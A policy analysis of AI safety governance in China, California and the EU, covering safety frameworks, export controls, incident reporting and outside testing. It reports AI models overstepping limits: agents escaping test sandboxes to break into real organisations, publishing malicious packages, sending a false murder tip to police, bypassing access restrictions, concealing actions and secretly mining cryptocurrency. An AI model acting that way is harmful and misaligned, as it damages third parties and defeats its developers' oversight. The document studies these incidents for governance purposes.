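The ethics-review rules make DeepSeek's December policy look a little less voluntary. Since December 2023, organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research have had to set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, including at least one from outside the organisation. DeepSeek's committee also has a minimum of seven members. If it is the committee the rules require, DeepSeek could not legally abolish it and would need to include an outside member, although press accounts mention only staff and invited experts. The rules do not require the committee to judge releases by DeepSeek's red lines, so that commitment remains voluntary.

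### Frameworks as legal duties in California and Europe

California and the European Union have done more to turn safety frameworks into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it substantially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

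The Seoul commitments already covered most of this, but breaking them had no legal consequence. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about whether a developer follows its framework. That is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company subject to these duties. The threat of a lawsuit probably matters more, because a suit could make internal documents public and damage the trust of customers and investors.

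SB 53 lets each developer write its own thresholds, which gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague, since precise thresholds would make the developer easier to sue. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. More precise wording would have made the dispute easier to settle.

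The European Union gives its regulator more say over the substance of safety commitments. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to do so, and signatories must write a safety framework, define levels of risk and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

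Like the CAC, the Commission can stop releases, but it can do so over dangers that China's registration tests barely cover. This power applies to both Mistral and DeepSeek if they offer a sufficiently capable model in the EU. The Commission enforces these rules, so France cannot simply excuse Mistral, and China has no part in the decision. However, the power is new, and a withdrawal order would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

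Signatories send the EU's AI Office their full framework but only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to manage the risk. SB 53 requires companies to publish their framework, although they may remove trade secrets and security details. Europeans can therefore check less for themselves than Californians can, and depend more on their regulator's willingness to act.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

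The US federal government has no law like SB 53. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 kept pre-release testing voluntary and specified that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop two models that were already on sale.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They returned on 1 July, after the department revoked the order.

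A private American developer with no state shareholder could lose control of its two best models overnight because of an official letter, so it too depended on its government's permission to operate. A government with that power could also make safety promises highly credible if it used the power when developers broke them.

It is less clear that safety was the purpose. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, attributes the controls to the models' hacking abilities. According to *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026), a second-hand summary of reporting by WIRED, officials worried about alleged Chinese ties at SK Telecom, a South Korean company with access to Mythos. The company denied any such ties. Amazon and others then reportedly found ways around Fable 5's safeguards. The alleged ties are a national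 security concern and the weak safeguards are a safety concern, and both may have played a part.

The terms of the order fit the first concern better. It required a licence for a Canadian nurse but not for an American criminal, although a flaw in the safeguards would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. An order aimed at unsafe behaviour would normally have named the flaw and allowed the model back once Anthropic had fixed it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the administration was still debating how to release the two models on 23 June, and described confusion across the industry about how to measure AI risk. Officials seem to have stopped the models before settling on a test for bringing them back.

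Commercial advantage is a poor explanation for the order, which hurt an American company just as GLM-5.2, a strong Chinese open model, was attracting praise. Political retaliation is harder to rule out, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. OpenAI avoided a public order by limiting the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request. This difference in treatment doesn't settle whether the order was retaliation, since OpenAI's model may have been less dangerous, the company may have been more cooperative, or officials may simply have liked it better.

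The limits on GPT-5.6 are therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's own restraint. The company might have chosen the same limits without being asked, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor and had little reason to test whether the request was optional.

The withdrawal also had drawbacks for safety. Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users worldwide that will be hard to repair, and notes that a Japanese developer advertised its model as free from the risk of export controls. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to "control their fate". If sudden orders push users towards models that nobody can switch off, governments will have less power over the next dangerous model. A government could limit this damage by publishing its criteria for such orders in advance and applying them to every developer.

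### China's draft export controls

On 7 July, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering its own controls on Chinese AI models. The Ministry of Commerce consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on how to keep the West from acquiring China's advanced technology and leading start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

The ministry published its draft on 16 October. It would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of export controls. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances and need official review to export restricted ones. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities.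 A ministry spokesperson said that such tools could be used against critical infrastructure and that the aim was to keep AI under human control, according to CCTV News (2026).

Under the draft, open-source releases would get near-automatic licences. The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so one company's release can loosen the rules for the next, as with DeepSeek's relative thresholds. Running a restricted model on someone else's servers abroad would need a licence, but access through an app or API would not, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). In June, by contrast, Washington treated access to a hosted model as an export.

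Companies already have to register before exporting the listed technologies, even though the catalogue is still a draft. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account linked to state television, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, at most six days after the announcement. Officials could hardly have done much new safety testing in that time, although they may already have known the models well. Registration at least gives officials a list of planned releases and a chance to object, which the 2023 measures did not.

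Some of the draft is plausibly about safety. It would ban all exports of tools that write malware, which is a strong response to something dangerous in almost anyone's hands. But a Chinese company could still develop such a tool and sell it in China, and the ban would not stop customers there from using it against foreigners.

Other parts of the announcement suggest that officials also want to protect a commercial lead. It covers solar panel production, where loss of control is not a concern. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which makes much more sense for trade secrets than for malware that still works. It also offers extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing launched in July, though membership does not reduce the threat from a country's hackers. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed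 AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) likewise suggests that the controls depend on how good a model is compared with others.

An outsider can ask the same three questions about either government's controls: whether a control depends on what the model can do or on who uses it, whether it also applies at home, and what would end it. The American order in June does badly on the first and third. The Chinese draft does better on the first, at least for malware, but worse on the other two. Neither government should get much credit for safety just for showing it can stop a release.

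### Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3

On 24 October, eight days after the draft appeared, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. The company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes.

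Moonshot must have chosen its training data before the draft came out, because eight days is too short to train a model of this size. It could still have been obeying the government, since newspapers had reported in July that controls were likely. The ministry also said it had listened to the main companies before publishing its draft, so Moonshot could have learned what officials wanted well before the public did.

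The draft would give open-source releases of restricted technology a near-automatic licence, so a company worried only about that rule had little reason to weaken its model. The ban on malware technology gives a stronger reason, especially as it may be unclear when the ban covers a general model. The draft also exempts API access, so Moonshot could have published the weaker version and kept the stronger one for paying API customers, but it appears to have launched the weaker version everywhere. This suggests that Moonshot went somewhat beyond what the draft required, though maintaining two versions would also have been expensive.

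Removing the hacking data was probably a small sacrifice, because the developer could still sell one of the best coding models. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, according to the launch post on the Kimi website. That put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Beijing and many customers would also welcome the announcement, so even a company with no interest in safety might have made it.

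The safety gain was limited too. The changes raised K3.1 Pro's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%, but it still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3. Because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, it probably keeps whatever K3 learned about hacking. Someone who has the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in. Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. If that frontier includes the best closed American models, Moonshot could release more dangerous models without breaking its promise.

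Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account frank but pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures before it released the weights. The weights let outsiders measure how well the reduced model hacks, but only Moonshot has the unreduced version. Outsiders therefore have to take the company's word for the 9.5-point gap between the two unless it lets someone test both.

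On 14 August, Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By 22 October, anyone could download the model, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

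Z.ai acted two months before the draft, but its restraint may not have been more voluntary than Moonshot's. The ministry had consulted Z.ai, among other companies, in July, so it may have known more about what was coming. Z.ai had also signed the Seoul commitments, which require it to hold back a model until safeguards bring the risk below its threshold. The two-week delay could reflect official pressure, that earlier promise or the company's own caution.

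A delay also protects people for less time than a weaker model does. Two weeks may give software companies time to fix flaws the model has found, and the developer time to train in better refusals. After that, attackers get the full model and can try to remove those refusals. Moonshot took the longer-lasting precaution, although it had signed neither the Seoul nor the AIIA commitments by July 2025. Its change stays in the weights, but determined users may be able to undo some of it.

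Moonshot and Z.ai became more cautious about the same skill within about ten weeks of each other, so they may have been responding to the same thing, possibly government pressure or alarm at how good the models had become. A better test of the companies' own caution would be a danger the draft does not mention, such as help with biological weapons. If Moonshot or Z.ai gave up useful abilities there, with no rule on the way and no official asking, outsiders would have much better reason to believe the next promise.

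## Reporting incidents to the state and to the public

When Z.ai warned in August about GLM-5.3's hacking skills, it was also advertising a strong product. A developer has much less to gain by admitting that one of its models has already broken into someone else's computers.

Before the public can learn of an incident, someone has to notice it, recognise that it matters and tell the victim or an official. Someone who is free to publish the information then has to decide to do so. Laws in China, California and the European Union deal mainly with reporting to officials, and mostly leave developers to detect incidents and decide whether to tell the public.

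### Four hours to tell a Chinese regulator

China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to domestic and foreign companies that build or run networks in the country, according to China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (2025). Most companies have four hours to report an incident to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, have one hour to report to their supervising department and the police. A provincial office must pass the more serious cases to the national CAC within an hour, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025).

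Lawyers disagree about which incidents companies have to report this fast. Mayer Brown reads the deadlines as applying to the top three of the rules' four severity levels. The lowest of those three includes incidents affecting the personal information of more than 1 million citizens, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). But Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* concludes that the deadlines cover every incident. If that is right, many companies probably break the rule often, and an official who wanted to punish one of them could easily find a violation.

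The definition of an incident is broad enough to include some AI failures. According to DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025), it covers harm to networks, systems or data from causes such as cyberattacks, human factors and software defects, if the harm affects the nation, society or the economy. If a model broke into a hospital's records, that could qualify even if nobody had told it to do so, but an escape from a test environment probably would not if the model was caught before it damaged anything.

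The duty to report also falls most naturally on the company that runs the damaged network, which may not know about the incident. The developer may be the only one with records of what its model did.

The rules give companies some reason to report incidents honestly. Officials can punish a company more heavily if it hides an incident that causes serious harm, and can be lenient with one that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. A developer that trusts officials to apply the rules this way has less to fear from reporting.

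A practice guide that TC260 released in September 2025 deals with AI more directly. It covers harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems, and sorts incidents into four levels. A flood of AI misinformation that threatened national security would rank at the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data one level below. Under the guide, a company should contain the incident, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model, tell regulators if it is significant, and review what went wrong.

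AI Safety in China notes that the guide does not mention loss of control. If a model copied itself to an outside server, staff would have to classify the event under an existing category, perhaps as a data leak. The report to regulators might then leave out the most worrying part. The guide does give companies a response team and a government contact, which they could use for more serious incidents later.

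### Log4j and the rules on software flaws

Companies in China must also report software flaws, even if no one has exploited them yet. Under rules that three agencies issued in July 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its own product has two days to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The rules generally forbid anyone to publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and they forbid passing unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

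The best-known case under these rules began in November 2021, when an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a flaw in Log4j, free software that records what a program is doing. Companies around the world used Log4j, and the flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. On 24 November Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains Log4j. The ministry heard about it from someone else on 9 December. Later that month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats.

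Alibaba Cloud had told the people who could fix the problem, as security researchers normally do and as the rules allow. The ministry complained that the company had not also told the government promptly. It is debatable whether the two-day deadline applied, since Log4j was not Alibaba's product and the rules only encourage others who find a flaw to report it. The suspension was a mild penalty, but Chinese companies learned from it that officials expect to be told early, whatever the rules say.

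The ministry may have its own reasons for wanting such information. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry's database of flaws was shared with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies can use unrepaired flaws to spy on people. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for this purpose, but no general US law requires private companies to hand over the ones they find.

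In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. If a Chinese developer had a similar accident, these rules would let it warn the software's maker, even an American one. It could not share unpublished details of the flaw with OpenAI or Anthropic, although they might be running the same software. It could say that a model had escaped without explaining how, but only if officials did not treat the escape itself as secret.

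China's state-secrets law makes it hard to predict whether incidents reported to the state will be made public. The law covers information about science, technology and the economy as well as defence, if its release could harm national security or interests. Until 2005, even the death tolls of natural disasters were state secrets. A revision that took effect in May 2024 also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets" (工作秘密), which are information they create or obtain in their work that is not a state secret but would do some damage if leaked. An incident report could become a work secret after a company sends it to a regulator.

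Officials do not seem to have used either category to suppress a report about an AI model, though a successful suppression would leave little evidence. A developer with military or state customers may keep quiet about an incident simply because it cannot be sure how officials will classify it. Publishing a secret is a crime, and a company that has told the regulator can usually stay silent in public safely.

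### Reporting duties in California and Europe

SB 53, the California law that requires safety frameworks, also requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot demand them. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

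The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports that depend on the harm. It also calls for regular updates until the developer has resolved the incident, followed by a final report.

| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline for the first report | What the public gets |
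|---|---|---|---|
| China, cybersecurity incidents | Provincial CAC office, or the police and a supervising department | Four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure | No duty to publish |
| China, software flaws | Industry ministry | Two days | Normally nothing until there is a fix |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
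| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | No general duty to publish |

China has by far the shortest deadlines, though within four hours a company can report little more than that something has gone wrong. California's law comes closest to covering loss of control, but only if the loss of control kills or injures someone, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

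Most of the break-ins that American developers disclosed in 2026 would probably fall outside that definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's case may come closer to meeting it, since The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their actions. The European deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits these cases better, but the report would go to the AI Office and not necessarily to the public.

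All of these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. A developer that barely monitors its models will therefore have fewer incidents to report than one that monitors them closely, and it can obey the law while missing most incidents.

### How the 2026 break-ins became public

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, announced that someone had broken into its systems but did not say who. Five days later OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that its own models were responsible, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. The models had escaped during a test.

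OpenAI missed a chance to act earlier. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, cited OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, in which the company acknowledged that an internal team had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May. The team's observation did not reach anyone who understood its significance. OpenAI might have published an account even if the victim had stayed silent, but the victim had already gone public and could have traced the attack before OpenAI published.

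On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests and began searching its records of 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic told the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

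In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In the most harmful case, Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour.

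No one outside Anthropic seems to have been about to expose these cases, so it deserves more credit for volunteering them than OpenAI does for its joint statement. But the earliest of the three dated from April, and Casar noted that nothing in Anthropic's reply to him suggested its own systems would have caught them. According to Casar, Anthropic also did not answer his question about how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted limits in the past year, and it did not release the logs he had requested. Although he can embarrass a company, a single member of Congress cannot force it to hand over documents.

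On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The company's first search had missed the case, and staff found it in August while assembling records for METR, which was preparing an outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Anthropic (2026) also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After further tests, the company concluded that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers edited the record to make that evidence clearer, Mythos 5 mostly continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

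Anthropic's second explanation was more damaging than the first, and few outsiders could have forced the company to give it, so the correction is fairly good evidence of sincerity. The correction also shows that an early report may not be very useful by itself. If Anthropic had filed one confidential form in July and never updated it, the regulator would still have the wrong explanation. The European code's requirement for updates and a final report is therefore at least as useful as its deadlines.

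Meta also confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, as CNN reported, and Google confirmed a similar case in September. The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. It is not clear whether reporters or the companies first revealed these cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported an incident from its tests of Claude Mythos 5 on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

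### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about less serious behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on what it could download. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. The company said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

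One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a message suggesting it might know something about a killing. The website marked the message as spam, so it never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October.

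The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic found the message on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and took another nine days to tell the police. Better monitoring in July would have shortened the delay, but a 15-day reporting deadline that started on discovery would not have.

Anthropic chose not to name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public knows about Philadelphia because its police department disclosed the incident. In a statement carried by CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), the department described Anthropic's report as still to come. An agency can keep its own case out of the news by staying quiet, and a government that depends on a developer's models may well prefer to do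 so.

The table sets out who or what prompted the disclosures whose history is reasonably clear.

| Case | First incident or warning | First public account | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | Late May, when staff saw warning signs | 16 July | The victim announced a break-in |
| First three Claude break-ins | April | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records |
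| Fourth Claude break-in | January | 9 September | Anthropic was preparing records for METR |
| False tip to police | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic's internal review, then the police statement |

No regulator appears to have forced any of these disclosures. The October report prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

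If Hugging Face had reported the attack only to officials, OpenAI might have settled the matter privately. Anthropic would have had no reason to search its records that week, and the April break-in might still be unknown.

### What Chinese developers have disclosed

No Chinese developer appears to have published a stand-alone report like these about its own models. The closest example is a few paragraphs in *Let It Flow*, a long technical paper that a team linked to Alibaba posted at the end of December 2025. *Let It Flow* describes an AI agent that, during reinforcement learning, opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had instructed it to do either. When the cloud's firewall raised alarms, the researchers first suspected an ordinary security breach, then matched the alarms to the agent's activity.

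This was a real loss-of-control incident, and the team could easily have left it out of the paper. No outside company had been harmed or could have exposed it, so the disclosure looks voluntary. But having no victims also meant the team had less to lose than Anthropic did. The team reported the incident as a research finding, which made it easy to overlook, and few people outside the field noticed it until March.

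DeepSeek's record of telling the public about incidents is more mixed. In January 2025 it announced that its services were under large-scale attack. Two days later the security firm Wiz revealed that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, exposing more than a million lines of records, including users' chats. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz warned it, but does not seem to have published its own account of the exposure.

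Chinese agencies have been more willing to issue public warnings. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly in China. A vulnerability database run by the industry ministry warned about it on 5 February, and the national cybersecurity response team did the same in mid-March. The Ministry of State Security then published guidance on using OpenClaw safely, which drew over a million views on one social network, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT and two universities also disclosed a flaw in the software, along with a fix.

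So Chinese officials sometimes publicize AI risks, and they can reach a very large audience when they do. But OpenClaw was not made by a Chinese company they hoped would succeed. CAICT omits companies' names from the test results it publishes, so the public can learn that many agents fail to refuse malicious tasks, but not which ones. Officials may well hold confidential reports about Chinese models too, but outsiders have no way to count them.

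### How much silence proves

Suppose that a developer can expect three serious incidents a year. Some of them will never become public, because the developer fails to notice them or decides not to publish. If incidents happen independently of one another and a share q of them becomes public, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare events, gives the chance that the public hears of none:

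P(no published incidents) = e^(−3q)

If the developer publishes 5% of its incidents, it has an 86% chance of publishing none in a given year, compared with 17% if it publishes 60%. These figures are hypothetical, but 60% is a reasonable level for a fairly open company. A developer that detected three-quarters of its incidents and published 80% of those would reach it.

An outsider usually wants to know whether a developer that reports no incidents is careful. Suppose half of all developers are careless and average three incidents a year each, while the careful half average 0.3.

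| Constructed example | Publishes 5% | Publishes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a careless developer has a silent year | 86% | 17% |
| Chance that a careful developer has a silent year | 99% | 84% |
| Chance that a silent developer is careful | 53% | 83% |

If developers publish almost no incidents, a year without a published incident raises the estimated probability that a developer is careful from 50% to only 53%, compared with 83% if they publish most incidents. The lack of Chinese reports of models breaking into other companies' systems is therefore very weak evidence that no such break-ins have happened. It is equally weak evidence of a cover-up, because a careful developer would have almost the same public record.

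For the same reason, the number of incidents a company admits is a poor basis for ranking it. Anthropic disclosed more cases than most of its rivals in 2026, but it also searched hundreds of millions of records for them, and a company that searched less would look better. The formula also assumes that every incident is equally likely to become public. This favors secretive systems, because officials and companies have the most reason to hide the worst incidents.

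### The case for confidential reports

Public silence would matter less if a competent regulator were receiving the reports and acting on them. A company may be franker in private, where customers and lawyers won't see what it says and its share price won't suffer, and it can include details that would help an attacker if published. Aviation authorities have long relied on confidential reports of near misses for this reason. A regulator that hears from every developer can also see patterns that no single company could. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and an official with similar reports from several companies might have spotted a shared weakness much sooner.

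Whether confidential reporting to a regulator works better than public disclosure depends on what the regulator does with the reports. For example, companies might admit three out of ten incidents if public disclosure is the only route, and eight if reports are confidential. Every developer can learn from the three public reports, but other developers learn from the confidential ones only if the regulator passes them on. The confidential system therefore spreads more lessons if the regulator shares at least four of the eight.

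The CAC has the staff and legal powers for such a system, and a four-hour deadline could help it contain an attack that is still spreading. The response to OpenClaw suggests that Chinese agencies can turn technical reports into useful public advice within weeks. They are less prepared to handle loss of control, because the official categories do not include it and a developer may never file a report. California will collect more relevant reports, but a yearly summary is too slow to warn another company about to make the same mistake.

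A regulator with a stake in the developer also has a reason to keep incident reports secret. If a DeepSeek model broke into a foreign company a month before DeepSeek's stock-market listing, officials would know that announcing it could hurt a company in which the national AI fund holds shares. They might order DeepSeek to fix the problem and say nothing. The model would be safer, but the victim might never learn why its data had leaked. American officials could be similarly tempted to conceal an incident involving a model that the Pentagon relies on, though the developer, a victim or an employee would find it easier to speak out in the United States.

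Confidential reporting can therefore make a developer safer without giving outsiders any more reason to believe its promises. A Brazilian hospital that runs a Chinese open-weight model cannot see the reports the CAC receives. Neither can the American government, unless the incident channel that Washington announced with Beijing in September carries them. A regulator could give outsiders some of this information without exposing anyone's secrets by publishing how many reports it received, of what kind and from which companies. None of the Chinese reporting rules requires the CAC to do so.

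## Outside testing: who chooses the tester, who pays and who publishes

Incident reports depend on a developer noticing that something went wrong and describing it honestly. An outside tester can look for problems that the developer missed or would rather not mention. A good result is stronger evidence when the tester is strict. In the earlier audit example, a pass from a strict auditor raised the estimated probability that a developer was sincere from 50% to 82%, while a pass from a lenient one raised it only to 60%.

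To judge how independent a tester is, it helps to know who selects it, who pays it, what access it gets, who controls publication, and whether a bad result can stop a release. A developer that can choose its tester has reason to avoid the strictest one. A tester that needs the next contract may soften its findings. A tester that can only use the public website cannot tell what a model would do without its filters.

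Letting developers choose their testers does the most harm when they also control publication. In the audit example, sincere developers passed 90% of the time and insincere ones 20%. Suppose each developer can hire three such auditors, whose errors are independent, and publish only the best result. Almost every sincere developer gets at least one pass, but so do 49% of insincere ones (1 − 0.8³). A published pass then raises the estimated probability that a developer is sincere to only 67%, even if every auditor works honestly.

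The table applies the five questions to seven testers, including two not mentioned earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US Commerce Department, and Apollo Research is a British-founded group that looks for signs that models deceive or scheme.

| Tester | Who selects it | Who funds it | Access | Who controls publication | Can a bad result stop a release? |
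|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Companies that register; itself for open models | Institute under the industry ministry | Varies; Z.ai reports giving testers a model without filters | CAICT, which mostly omits names | Not directly |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Itself | Government backers | Mostly released models | Itself | No |
| Concordia AI's platform | Itself | Concordia AI, which has also worked for DeepSeek | Mostly released models | Itself | No |
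| CAISI | Developers, by agreement; itself for open models | US government | Early versions; downloaded weights | US government; developers in their own reports | Not directly, but the government can delay a release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers, by agreement | British government | Early versions | Itself, sometimes after company review | No |
| METR | Developers, by agreement | Donations; no fees for evaluations | Early versions, some company documents | METR, sometimes with company approval | No |
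| Apollo Research | Developers, by agreement | Grants and commercial work | Early versions | Apollo, sometimes with company approval | No |

CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory could survive a dispute with a developer, but probably not one with the government. METR and Apollo can criticise a government freely, but a developer that dislikes their findings can refuse them early access to its next model.

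### How CAICT tests models

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and recruits participants through the AIIA. It invited companies to register their models for the first round of 2026, planned to test them in June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. ChinAI is a newsletter of translations by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University.

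A certificate may help a company sell to hospitals or city governments, so careful developers have a reason to register, but a developer that expects to do badly can stay away. Unless CAICT also publishes a list of registrants, outsiders cannot tell a company that failed from one that never took part.

CAICT's most revealing results came from testing 15 open-source coding models. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT released ratings in July 2025 and the full results that November. It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high.

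The tests covered accidental faults as well as misuse. Testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain what code does. People without expertise who asked for attacks in plain language got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China. In 9.5% of cases the code could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards, and resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7% of the time.

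A ministry institute published these figures even though they are embarrassing for three of China's best-known developers. But ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results, so a hospital choosing between Qwen and GLM, Zhipu's model family, would learn little. At least five Qwen models must have been rated medium or high risk, because 11 of the 15 models were and only six came from DeepSeek or Zhipu. Neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu can be tied to a poor rating in this way.

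CAICT had less need to offer anonymity than a tester that must persuade companies to submit their models, because anyone could download these models and CAICT did not need permission to test them. It may have withheld the names to stay on good terms with the companies it convenes. CAICT has named a model at least once, when it tested DeepSeek's R1 with Ant Group and found sensitive content in 6% of its reasoning. It did not name the Chinese model whose rate of harmful answers rose by 200% under attack.

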